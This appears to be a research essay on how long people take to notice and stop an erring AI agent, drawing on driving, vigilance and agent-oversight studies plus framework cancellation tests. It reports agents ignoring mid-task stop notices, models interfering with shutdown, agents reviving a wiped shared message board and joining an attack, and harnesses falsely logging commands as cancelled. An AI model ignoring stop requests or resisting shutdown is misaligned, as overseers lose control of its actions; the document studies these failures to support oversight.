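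Both of those experiments still asked drivers to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 people during everyday driving with Level 2 systems. Some of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, a driver-assistance system, so the drivers are not a random sample. The paper analyzes only the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was following the lane or another car, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

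Many of these drivers took over without being asked, so there was no request from which to time the takeover. Wang and Zhou instead measured from the moment the assistance switched off. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the switch-off in 65.6% of cases, usually by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers had noticed a problem themselves, as an AI agent's supervisor must, but the recordings can't show how long the problem had been noticeable.

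The danger often grew after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou tracked time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This delay also depends on how the cars were moving, so it is not a reaction time. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter were unresolved after five seconds.

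Part of this delay is physical, because a car has momentum and takes time to slow down after the driver brakes. An agent has no momentum, but a command that keeps running after the agent is stopped has a similar effect.

### Applying the driving results to agents

Driving data can help estimate how quickly a person will stop an AI agent because in both tasks the person has to re-engage with a machine that has been working without their help, often while they were busy with something else. Most things that slow a driver should also slow an agent's supervisor, including an unexpected problem, a silent warning and a lack of urgency. However, the two tasks differ in what the person knows and has to do. Some of these differences raise the estimate and others lower it.

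A takeover request tells the driver when to act. An agent usually gives no signal when it makes a mistake, so the total must also include detection time, D. The 0.58 seconds that drivers lost without a request is a poor estimate of D, because those drivers could still see an event on the road to react to. Takeover time slightly overstates R, because it includes the time taken to perceive the request, which R leaves out.

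A driver who hears the takeover request knows to take the wheel, but an agent's user who sees an unfamiliar command has to work out whether it is a mistake, and then whether to stop the agent, correct it or let it continue. This makes R longer. The driving data can't show by how much, because the situations that required a choice were also more urgent. Drivers who had to choose between braking and steering averaged 2.66 seconds, while those who only had to hold the car in its lane averaged 3.43 seconds, a difference that Zhang and colleagues attribute to urgency.

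People respond faster when they see a reason to hurry, such as a stationary car ahead. After allowing for other conditions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a driver doing a visual task takes 2.15 seconds to take over when the situation is urgent and 3.43 seconds when it isn't. A line of text naming a deleted folder may not look urgent, even when the loss is permanent, so the slower figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how long a person takes to stop an AI agent.

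A driver has to return hands and feet to the controls, and may have to put something down first. To stop an agent, a user already at the keyboard may need only to press one key, which makes R shorter. The stop sign experiment, with its mean of 0.87 seconds, comes closest to this case, since the signal was clear and the drivers knew what to do. The advantage disappears if the user has to find the right window, unlock a phone or type a message. The 6-second buffer doesn't apply to stopping an agent, because most of it is for steering and steadying a car.

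**Practice.** Participants took over repeatedly in most of the experiments, and their second takeover was about a second faster than their first. The motorway drivers were asked to take back control about once a minute. Few people supervising an agent will have practised stopping a destructive command, so R should be longer for them. But regular Claude Code users interrupt it fairly often for ordinary reasons, so they will at least know which key to press.

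Drivers are always in the car, but an agent's user may be in another room, which lengthens D. The missing data on participants who never reacted therefore matter more for agents than for cars.

The robot study described earlier provides a rough check on the net effect of these differences. Participants took about five seconds on average to notice a wrong action and say a single stop command, longer than the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although speaking a command is easier than resuming control of a car. This is consistent with the idea that recognising an error takes longer than responding to an alarm, but we can't settle this from the comparison because a robot arm starting to move is a different cue from a car's warning sound.

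A reasonable low value for R is about 0.9 seconds, for someone who is watching, has a finger near the key and knows exactly what to stop. A fair typical value is about 3 seconds, which is close to both the mean in simulators and the median on the motorway. A value of 10 seconds for slow responders roughly matches the one-in-a-hundred estimate above, though people who hesitate over whether to stop the agent could take far longer.

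## How long people take to notice an unannounced error

The response times above start when a person knows that something is wrong. Detection time, D, is the time between the error and that moment. It is usually the longest part of the delay and the part researchers know least about. Most agent errors are silent failures, meaning that no alarm or request announces them. A command that deletes the wrong folder runs as smoothly as one that deletes the right folder, and the harness displays both in the same way.

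Some errors look like normal work until someone encounters the result. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language requests, that wrote a login check with its logic inverted. The check blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing caught the mistake during building or publishing, so more than 170 applications went live with it, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

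Before a person notices an error, a visible sign of it has to appear, and the person has to look at that sign and recognise it as a mistake. Any of these steps can account for most of the delay. The total delay is difficult to measure outside a laboratory because someone has to work out from the logs when the error began. People who never notice an error are left out of the averages, like the drivers who never reacted.

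An agent may also correct itself before anyone sees the problem. *When to Intervene (2026)* presents 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites, documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, and in 553 of those recoveries the record shows a point where the agent recognised its mistake. A person reading along could learn of the error at that point, though only after it had happened. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so current ones may recover more often. Because agents often recover, a supervisor has a reason to wait when something looks odd, but waiting is a poor policy if the next action can't be undone.

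### Silent failures in cars

The drivers described earlier who got no takeover request could still see an event on the road. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues tested a subtler failure in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). Participants supervised a simulated car that steered itself around a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the computer added a constant error to the steering, so the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

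The severity of each failure was the time the car would have taken to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. Call this time F. The average time still left when drivers took over was about 0.33 + 0.36F seconds, so the time they took was:

F − (0.33 + 0.36F) = 0.64F − 0.33

Drivers took about 1.6 seconds to respond when the car would have left the lane in 3 seconds, and about 2.7 seconds when it would have left in 4.7 seconds. These times include both D and R.

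Drivers were slower to respond to a gentler failure. Mole and colleagues suggest that people may add up the error they see over time, so a small error has to last longer before they respond. If the same holds for people supervising agents, they would take much longer to notice an agent that rounds every figure in a spreadsheet slightly wrongly than one that empties the sheet.

Drivers in this experiment performed close to their best because every trial contained a failure, although some were negligible, and supervising the car was their main task. In some trials, they also had to listen for target letters, which delayed their response by only about 0.1 seconds. Drivers left the road in just 0.25% of trials. Response times still varied widely, and about 61% of the variability in the study's predictions came from differences between the same driver's responses to similar failures. In simulations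 of plausible failures on real roads, the study's model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

Drivers respond sooner when they can foresee a failure. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, reports on 16 drivers trained to recognise situations their automated car could not handle. They changed where they looked before predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in unpredictable ones. Similarly, users who know where an agent tends to go wrong could watch those steps more closely.

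People can fail to avoid a hazard even while looking at it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation in cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this.

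Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, similarly found that drivers using partial automation braked or steered significantly later than those driving manually, although the automation made no consistent difference to when they first looked at the hazard.

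The researcher whose agent is deleting her measurements could make the same mistake. She may see a data file's name in a delete command and assume the agent has already copied the file elsewhere. D then continues, even though she has seen the evidence, until something convinces her that the agent is wrong. Prompting her to confirm that she is still watching would not help.

### Stopping a robot that errs

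The *Mirror Eyes* experiment is closer to supervising an agent, because participants had given the robot a task, such as putting a red bottle on a white plate, and judged whether it was doing what they asked. The averages given earlier are for trials in which it went for the wrong object. People took about 5.5 seconds when the robot had ordinary eyes drawn on a screen, and about 4.7 seconds when the eyes also showed a reflection of whatever it was looking at.

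When the robot picked up the right object but chose the wrong plate, the averages were 15.76 and 14.58 seconds. These times include the wait for the robot to pick up the object, because the experimenters started the clock when the software function for the whole action began. The difference of about ten seconds from the first mistake therefore does not mean people took that much longer to react. The shorter times for the first mistake also include some waiting for the robot to move.

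The robot looked at the wrong plate before moving the object there, so an attentive participant could stop it before the move. The fastest participant with the mirrored eyes stopped it after 4.29 seconds, while nobody with the ordinary eyes did so in under 14 seconds. Most participants with the mirrored eyes appeared to notice the glance but waited until the arm moved before saying "stop". The experimenters suggest that a glance is ambiguous because the robot might only be scanning the table. A line in an AI agent's plan can also be ambiguous, so a user who sees it may still wait for the agent to act before stopping it.

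Participants in this experiment had good reason to expect mistakes, because the robot made a mistake in two-thirds of the trials. Each person watched only six short trials. Someone whose agent has worked correctly all week would probably take longer to notice an error.

### Watching for a long time

Psychologists have studied lapses in monitoring since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, who published the results in 1948, had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened rarely and at irregular times. The share of jumps they caught fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour and then declined much more slowly. This drop is called the vigilance decrement.

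Researchers disagree about why people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching for rare events uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Others think the task is too dull to hold attention, so people's minds wander. Researchers also disagree about whether watchers become worse at telling a signal from the background or less willing to report one because signals are so rare. A break should help a tired watcher, while a reluctant one may need a reminder that errors do happen.

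It is unclear how large the vigilance decrement would be in people supervising agents. Mackworth's signal was faint and vanished at once, whereas a command stays in the log, where a user can reread it. Most agent turns also end within a minute, so the effect would matter most in very long turns or over a day of short ones. The drop in refusals of dangerous commands during Anthropic's approval study resembles a vigilance decrement, but that study measured decisions about requests already on the screen.

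A watcher's experience with the machine also matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on automation and notes that reliable systems can make people complacent, so that they monitor less. One of the paper's interviewees checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another watched YouTube while Codex worked. In these cases the person has stopped watching, so the time spent on the task is irrelevant.

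### When the agent writes faster than a person reads

Even someone who never looks away can fall behind. Suppose an agent writes g words a second and a person starts reading at the same moment, at v words a second, with g greater than v. At time t the agent has written gt words, and the latest of them contains an error. The reader needs gt/v seconds from the start to get there. The delay between the error and the moment the reader reaches it is:

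gt/v − t = t(g/v − 1)

Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which combines 190 studies, gives an average of 238 words a minute, or about 4 a second, for adults silently reading English non-fiction. If an agent writes 20 words a second and makes an error after 60 seconds, the error is at the 1,200th word. A reader who starts when the agent does reaches it after 300 seconds, 240 seconds after the agent wrote it. An agent making 12 tool calls a minute would start 48 more in that time, if its turn lasted that long.

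A coding agent can realistically produce 20 words a second during a busy stretch. The median Codex step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues produced 184 tokens and took about 6 seconds, which is about 23 words a second at the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. If the harness hides the reasoning, which made up about 41% of the output, the reader sees about 13 words a second. At that rate, the delay for an error one minute in is about 140 seconds.

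Faster models make this problem worse than one would expect from their number of steps. At 750 tokens a second, the same step takes 3.4 seconds, so the text arrives at about 41 words a second and the delay grows from about 280 seconds to about 550.

The formula assumes a steady stream of text. More generally, the delay is the number of unread words when the error appears, divided by the reading speed. In the example, the reader has read 240 of 1,200 words after a minute, leaving 960. While the agent waits for a slow command, the reader can catch up at 4 words a second. The reader may therefore reach an error almost at once if it follows a five-minute test run, but may take minutes to reach one in a burst of short steps.

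Reading speed is also probably an optimistic value for v, because Brysbaert's average is for ordinary prose, and checking a command means working out what it will do. Someone who skims one word in five can keep up with 20 words a second, but if the error appears in only one place and nothing draws attention to it, they have about a four in five chance of missing it altogether.

Reading only the commands is a better strategy than skimming at random. If a command averages ten words, an agent making 12 calls a minute writes 2 words of commands a second, which a reader can follow comfortably. At 60 calls a minute it writes 10 words a second, which is too fast to follow. The reader also misses errors that the commands don't show, such as a wrong assumption in the reasoning or a mistake inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

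A summary of an agent's actions gives the user less to read, but the harness can write it only after the actions have happened, so the user learns of the first one late. The summary may also leave out the detail that would have shown the mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three short displays of a computer-use agent's finished work. Twelve people who worked at a large technology company recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the list, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

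Many participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, since a sensible sequence of steps can contain one badly executed step. The log can also be wrong. In an earlier part of the research, a participant believed a log that recorded the agent adding three items to a food order, but the cart held only two.

### What people catch when they check an agent's work

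The best evidence on agents comes from experiments in which people reviewed work the agent had already finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first had 12 people run three browser tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a computer-use agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of the attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

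The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then. Because the agent was slow, most of the twelve said they would rather do something else while it worked and come back to review the result.

In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed twelve new participants as they judged whether finished answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The table compares the existing display of the agent's steps with a new one that added the requirements, the assumptions and links to the evidence.

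| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time to accept a wrong answer | 252 s | 234 s |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they did not catch more of them. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Scores were slightly higher with the new display because participants wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the old display. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, which could make them less likely to check again. With only 12 participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain.

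Participants who accepted a wrong answer spent nearly as long on it as those who rejected one, so more time did not necessarily mean a better check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere. The five-minute limit probably also made the times more similar.

Dissanayake and colleagues compared silent errors with announced ones. Each of their 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks, and in two the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. One silent defect was in a billing program that failed to subtract refunds. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

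Participants readily identified the announced failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The share ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the overall 39% can't be generalized to other agent errors. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

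In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than run the required checks, for example by testing an example of their own or asking the agent to look again. In only 35 did they produce a result that could reveal the defect. In five of those, they saw the result but did not realise what it meant, much like the drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, including giving the agent instructions and repairing the code, so the time to notice was shorter. They don't show that spending longer led to success, because fixing a defect itself takes time. People who succeeded spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

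An announced failure made people more careful for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If it is right, a single success can restore a user's trust in an agent much faster than Mackworth's watchers lost their concentration.

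Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling people which errors they missed could plausibly shorten D. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback.

Watching an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents (2025)*, 22 people used websites designed to manipulate them, such as a shop that had already ticked a box for sharing their data. They did half the tasks themselves and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, do the other half. Supervision still usually helped them avoid the manipulation. They avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of cases when supervising the agent and 33% when working alone.

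Two of the weaker results show the limits of supervision. Participants avoided unnecessary account registration in 25% of cases when they supervised Operator, compared with 40% when they browsed alone, and avoided the hidden information trap in 33%, compared with 20%. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, and the supervised rates also depend on how well Operator itself behaved. The researchers concluded that people focused so narrowly on the path the agent had chosen that they were less aware of the rest of the page.

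None of these three experiments timed how long people took to notice an error while the agent was still working, which is what the formula for N needs. The available figures suggest that D varies widely with what the person is doing. Someone who watches one visible action and knows what should happen might take about 4 seconds (roughly the *Mirror Eyes* average minus 0.9 seconds for the response). Someone who reads everything a busy agent writes could be minutes behind. For someone who comes back to review finished work, D is the time they were away plus about four minutes. Reviewers in these experiments missed roughly half of the errors.

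## What keeps running after a person presses stop

Once the researcher has noticed the wrong file name and pressed the stop key, D and R are over and her speed no longer matters. The agent can still complete actions during the delivery time, S, and the term k counts any that start after the harness has accepted the stop. The outcome now depends on how many programs are working for the agent and whether the stop reaches each of them.

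The person's key press goes to the interface, which passes it to the harness. At that moment the harness may be waiting for the model's reply, running a command that has launched other programs (its child processes), and supervising a helper agent that has sent a request to another company's server. The table shows how the stop commonly affects each of these parts, though products differ.

| Part | What ends at once | What can still finish | What can start afresh |
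|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Approval questions, if the harness withdraws them | Nothing | A turn based on a message that was waiting in the queue |
| Harness | New tool calls and model requests | Clean-up code | The old task, after a restart |
| Model request | The reply, when the harness closes the connection | File reads that began before the reply was complete | The same request, if the harness treats the stop as a failure |
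| Running tool | A tool that checks for cancellation | A tool that doesn't check | The same call, when someone resumes the run |
| Child processes | Programs in the group that the harness kills | Programs that have detached from the group | Jobs that the agent scheduled for later |
| Helper agents | Helpers that the harness tracks | Tasks they have already received | Helpers that pick up queued work |
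| Remote services | Often nothing | Jobs the service has accepted | The service's own retries |

The model request is the easiest part to stop, because a reply has no effect until the harness acts on it. However, Joshi notes that some harnesses save time by starting simple reads while the model is still writing. If the harness then discards the reply, a command it started can keep running under an identifier the model never received.

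### Asking the model to stop

Typing "stop" into the chat differs from pressing the stop key because the message usually goes to the model as part of the conversation. If the harness holds the message for the next turn, the deletions finish before the model receives it. If the harness adds the message to the running turn, the model receives it within a step, but its next reply may still contain another deletion.

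In the OpenClaw case of February 2026, messages had no effect on the agent, so Meta director Summer Yue had to end its processes on her computer. The operating system ends a process whether or not the model has read anything.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents obey an instruction to stop that arrives mid-task. Each agent logged in to a server to check its health, choosing its own commands to look up disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. After the first or second command, it received a notice to issue no further commands and report back. In 20 trials the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. Half the trials used GPT-4o and half GPT-4o mini.

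None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice was in the command output, no agent mentioned it afterwards. When it was a message, all 20 agents acknowledged it, but only after finishing the work. The average is low because the task was short. An agent that finishes its job before obeying will run to the end of its turn, and the longest turns in the logs of Zhu and colleagues contained more than a hundred calls.

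GPT-4o is an old model, so Munirathinam also tested others. With the same server and the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. A further experiment used a simulated task and six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and each of the others stopped in between 0 and 5 of 20. Across the 120 trials of this experiment, the agents stopped in 28 and carried out 195 actions after the notice.

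These rates may understate how often agents would obey their own user. Attackers also plant instructions in command output, so a model that ignores a notice there may be doing what its developers want. But that can't explain the first experiment, where agents also ignored a message in the conversation.

In the six-model experiment, Munirathinam also tested a small harness check that searched each tool result for the notice and ended the loop when it found one. The check stopped the agent in all 120 trials, with no further actions, and never triggered in 60 trials without a notice. This was almost guaranteed, because an agent can't act once its loop has ended. The check works only if the operator controls the loop.

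Agents withdrew more often when asked before they had started. When the server asked at login, GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. A notice asking agents to slow down did not measurably change how many commands they ran, so asking may not be a practical way to reduce r. However, the task often took only one command, which left little room to slow down. Munirathinam also cites experiments in which several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

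A message that changes the goal takes effect gradually, if at all. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, agents attempted 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Partway through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a condition. Success rates rose for about the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. Ten actions take almost a minute and a half at the 7 actions a minute estimated earlier for agents that click.

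Even then, many agents did not achieve the new goal. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 actions, and the weakest in about 23%. These success rates don't distinguish agents that kept working on their old assumptions from agents that could not have done the task at all. A user who wants nothing more to happen is better off stopping the agent before sending the correction.

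### Races inside the harness

A stop that the harness enforces can still fail if it arrives just as a tool launches. The harness may check for a stop, find none and launch the tool as the researcher presses the key. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. Checking immediately before every launch makes the time between the check and the launch very short.

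Retries create another race. If the model's provider is overloaded, the harness waits and tries again, or switches to a backup model. Joshi warns that a harness may treat a stop during this wait as another failure and send a new request, even though the user has just told it to stop.

A stop can also leave a false record. If the researcher presses stop while an approval question is open, the harness has to close the question. It may do so by sending the model a message that the user denied the command and that the model should not retry it, even though the researcher refused nothing. Joshi recommends separate wording for a command that nobody refused, one that did not run, one that did not finish, and one that another agent stopped.

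To test for these races, he replaces the model's provider with a script that can hold a request open for as long as needed. The tester then presses stop at six different points:

- before the request is sent
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval question is open
- during a slow piece of clean-up or checking code
- while a tool is running
- during a wait before a retry

After each stop, the test checks that no new tool or request has started and that no child process is still alive. It orders requests by number because two events can occur in the same millisecond, which would make a request sent just before the stop look as if it came after. Joshi repeats the approval and slow-code cases thirty times. Thirty repetitions have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching a race that occurs in one run out of ten, but only about a 26% chance of catching one that occurs in one run out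 of a hundred. One of his own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause.

Joshi's harness passed its tests for starting nothing new, withdrawing approval questions and stopping helpers, but it failed in one-shot mode, where a user runs a single task from the command line. In all three runs, the 30-second command kept running after Ctrl-C. The harness immediately recorded it as "aborted before completion", but the command finished its work, and the program then reported a normal exit. In the researcher's case, the screen would say that the deletion had been cancelled while it was still going on. If she later asked the agent what it had deleted, it would have the same false record to work from.

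Timeouts can fail in the same way. In the same mode, Joshi gave a command a 3-second limit, and the harness reported a timeout, but the command kept running and held the turn open for 45 seconds. Killing the whole harness worked better than pressing stop, ending the command in all three runs. In some other harnesses, though, a tool's process keeps running after a crash. Results from a single harness show how a stop can fail, but not how often it does.

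Work can also resume after a successful stop. Harnesses often keep a record of unfinished work to recover from a crash, and Joshi describes how this record can survive a deliberate stop, so that the next restart continues the task. Many harnesses also let a long command run in the background after a turn ends, then start a new turn when it finishes. If the stop doesn't end that command, the agent could start working again.

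### Tools that run on after a cancellation

Many developers build their agents on a framework, a library that provides the agent's loop, the approval questions and the cancel function. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks using small programs with no AI model. Each program ran a tool that wrote a line to a log when it took effect. Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working and checked whether the line appeared after the framework had reported the cancellation.

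In all five Python frameworks, a blocking tool, which keeps control until it has finished, still took effect after the cancellation. Three of the five allowed a fair test of asynchronous tools, which regularly hand control back to the framework. Those stopped cleanly, because the framework can deliver a cancellation each time it gets control. In the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even an asynchronous tool took effect after the cancellation. Users have reported similar failures, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after someone cancelled it.

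Two tools that do the same task may behave differently after a stop because their programmers wrote them differently, and a user can't see which kind the agent is running. Khan found that cancellation also depends on how a job is written in Temporal, a system that companies use to run long jobs reliably. A job that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and did nothing more, while an otherwise identical job that never reported back finished its work.

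If N counts tool calls, a blocking tool that keeps running after the stop only keeps c, the number of cancelled actions, at zero. If N counts effects, a script that is halfway through deleting a thousand files and keeps running adds every remaining deletion to k.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven frameworks and protocols offer an operator, based on their documentation and released code. Two of the seven are protocols, or shared rules for communication between programs. A2A lets agents hand tasks to one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data.

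| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | Work already under way | Going back or restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The receiver tries to cancel, but may not succeed | No such function |
| LangGraph | One run or many | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started | Rewinding repeats every later step |
| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools and code-running processes end; blocking tools and the current message finish | Restores a saved state |
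| CrewAI | Nothing directly; it has time and iteration limits | Human review comes after the work has run | Replay repeats every later task |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run, at once or after the turn | Asynchronous tools end when they next hand back control; blocking tools run on | Restores a saved state |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation | No such function |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents, or the whole runtime | Agents that have received a message continue | Restores a saved state |

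The MCP rule is the most explicit. In the wording Zhan and colleagues quote, the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The receiver may be another company's payment service or mail server. The harness can therefore follow the protocol and report a successful stop while the remote job keeps running. Anyone who needs to be certain that the job has stopped would have to check the remote service.

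### What runs while an agent waits for approval

An agent that appears to be waiting for approval may still be doing other work. Khan found that this happens in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. If the model requests two tool calls in one reply and only one needs approval, the framework holds that call and runs the other, and rejecting the held call doesn't undo the one that ran.

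In one of Khan's tests, the second call sent a real web request that arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. No human could have reacted in time, because the framework had already run the second call by the time it handed control back to anyone who could reject the first. The request always got through when Khan varied the script's pause from 0 to 2 seconds.

At most one step's work continues in this way. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval question. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the question ran during the pause, while none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. Steps in the logs of Zhu and colleagues averaged only 1.2 calls, so probably nothing else runs during a typical pause.

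How often this problem occurs depends on the task. On three tasks Khan chose because they tended to trigger it, four models running in LangGraph caused it in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o caused it in 44% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9%. On ordinary customer-service tasks from a benchmark Khan did not write, models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But when a job required two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs.

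Resuming after a pause can also repeat an action. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so if the step sent an email before asking the user for approval, it sends the email again after the user approves. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

Khan proposes a separate program that every action has to pass through before it takes effect. The program held all the actions that had escaped in the 1,200 runs, and in another test it added about a millisecond per action. It can't hold actions from any tool that a developer forgets to route through it, and Khan is evaluating his own product.

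### Helper agents and errors that have already spread

When several agents work together, stopping the one that made a mistake may not stop the mistake from affecting the others. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart-home service in which a planner gave an assistant a schedule containing a wrong entry. The assistant answered users' requests and operated a desk lamp, and the error stayed in its shared memory from one request to the next.

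An alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, the assistant had carried out 7 lamp commands affected by the error. Another 13 could still be prevented, and the first of these came 7.6 seconds after the alert (these figures are medians). Someone who took 3 seconds to respond could have prevented all 13, while someone who took 10 would have missed at least the first. A person would have had to work out the source of the error, which the alert named correctly and at once.

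Blocking the planner's faulty output prevented none of the 13 commands, because the assistant had already read it. Cutting the planner's future connections to other agents prevented only two. Shutting down the assistant prevented all 13 but also stopped it from answering questions. Cancelling queued commands would rarely have helped. Across seven other test workflows, only 1 of the 76 preventable actions had been issued when the alert came, and agents that had not yet acted would issue the rest.

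Airlock, a system proposed by Zhan and colleagues, records which agent has read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses this record to hold only the actions that the output could have influenced. It prevented all 13 lamp commands and left an unrelated automation running. With the standard controls, cancelling only the faulty agent through A2A prevented every later harmful action in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling all the agents did so in all 42 runs but lost all the work that was at risk.

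Restarting an agent from an earlier point can make it repeat work. In LangGraph, rewinding to a point before the fault prevented the harmful actions, but the system then had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside devices. An error can also remain in an agent's memory after a stop. In all 55 smart-home runs with the late alert, the assistant had already stored the wrong schedule, and none of its later answers were correct.

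New agents can also revive work that a person has stopped. Zhan and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI's test agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the store, but the conditions that had produced the board remained, and within two days newly started agents had built another. Many of the agents using the second board later joined the attack.

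### Values for the delivery time

The best measurements of S come from Airlock's own tests, where an automatic alert replaces the key press. Every necessary control was in force a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten. At the busiest of three sites, however, one control command in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or longer. The machines were close together on a fast network, so a stop sent over the internet could take longer. When Zhan and colleagues added a 4-second delay, the median rose to 6.17 seconds.

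The delay can be much longer when a central program has to work out what to stop. In a test with 63 agents on 63 simulated sites, the records that Airlock depends on reached its coordinator 52 to 91 seconds late. Airlock prevented every later harmful action in only one of 22 runs with 63 agents. A command to stop everything would not need those records.

A harness that checks for a stop only once per step adds the rest of the current step to S. If L is the length of a step and someone presses stop at a random moment, the average wait is:

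E[L²] / (2 E[L])

Here E means the average. The square appears because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long step than a short one. The average wait is at least half the average step, and often much more when step lengths vary widely. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the average step took about 28 seconds, so the average wait would be at least 14 seconds. Fewer actions start during the wait than its length suggests, because only the calls left in that step can start, and most steps contain one call.

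For a harness that checks for a stop request before every action, 0.2 seconds is a reasonable low value for S and 2.3 seconds a reasonable high one. Neither value applies to someone who, like Yue, has to get to another device first. If the person can only send a chat message and the model ignores it, S lasts until the turn ends.

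## Calculating the actions completed before a halt

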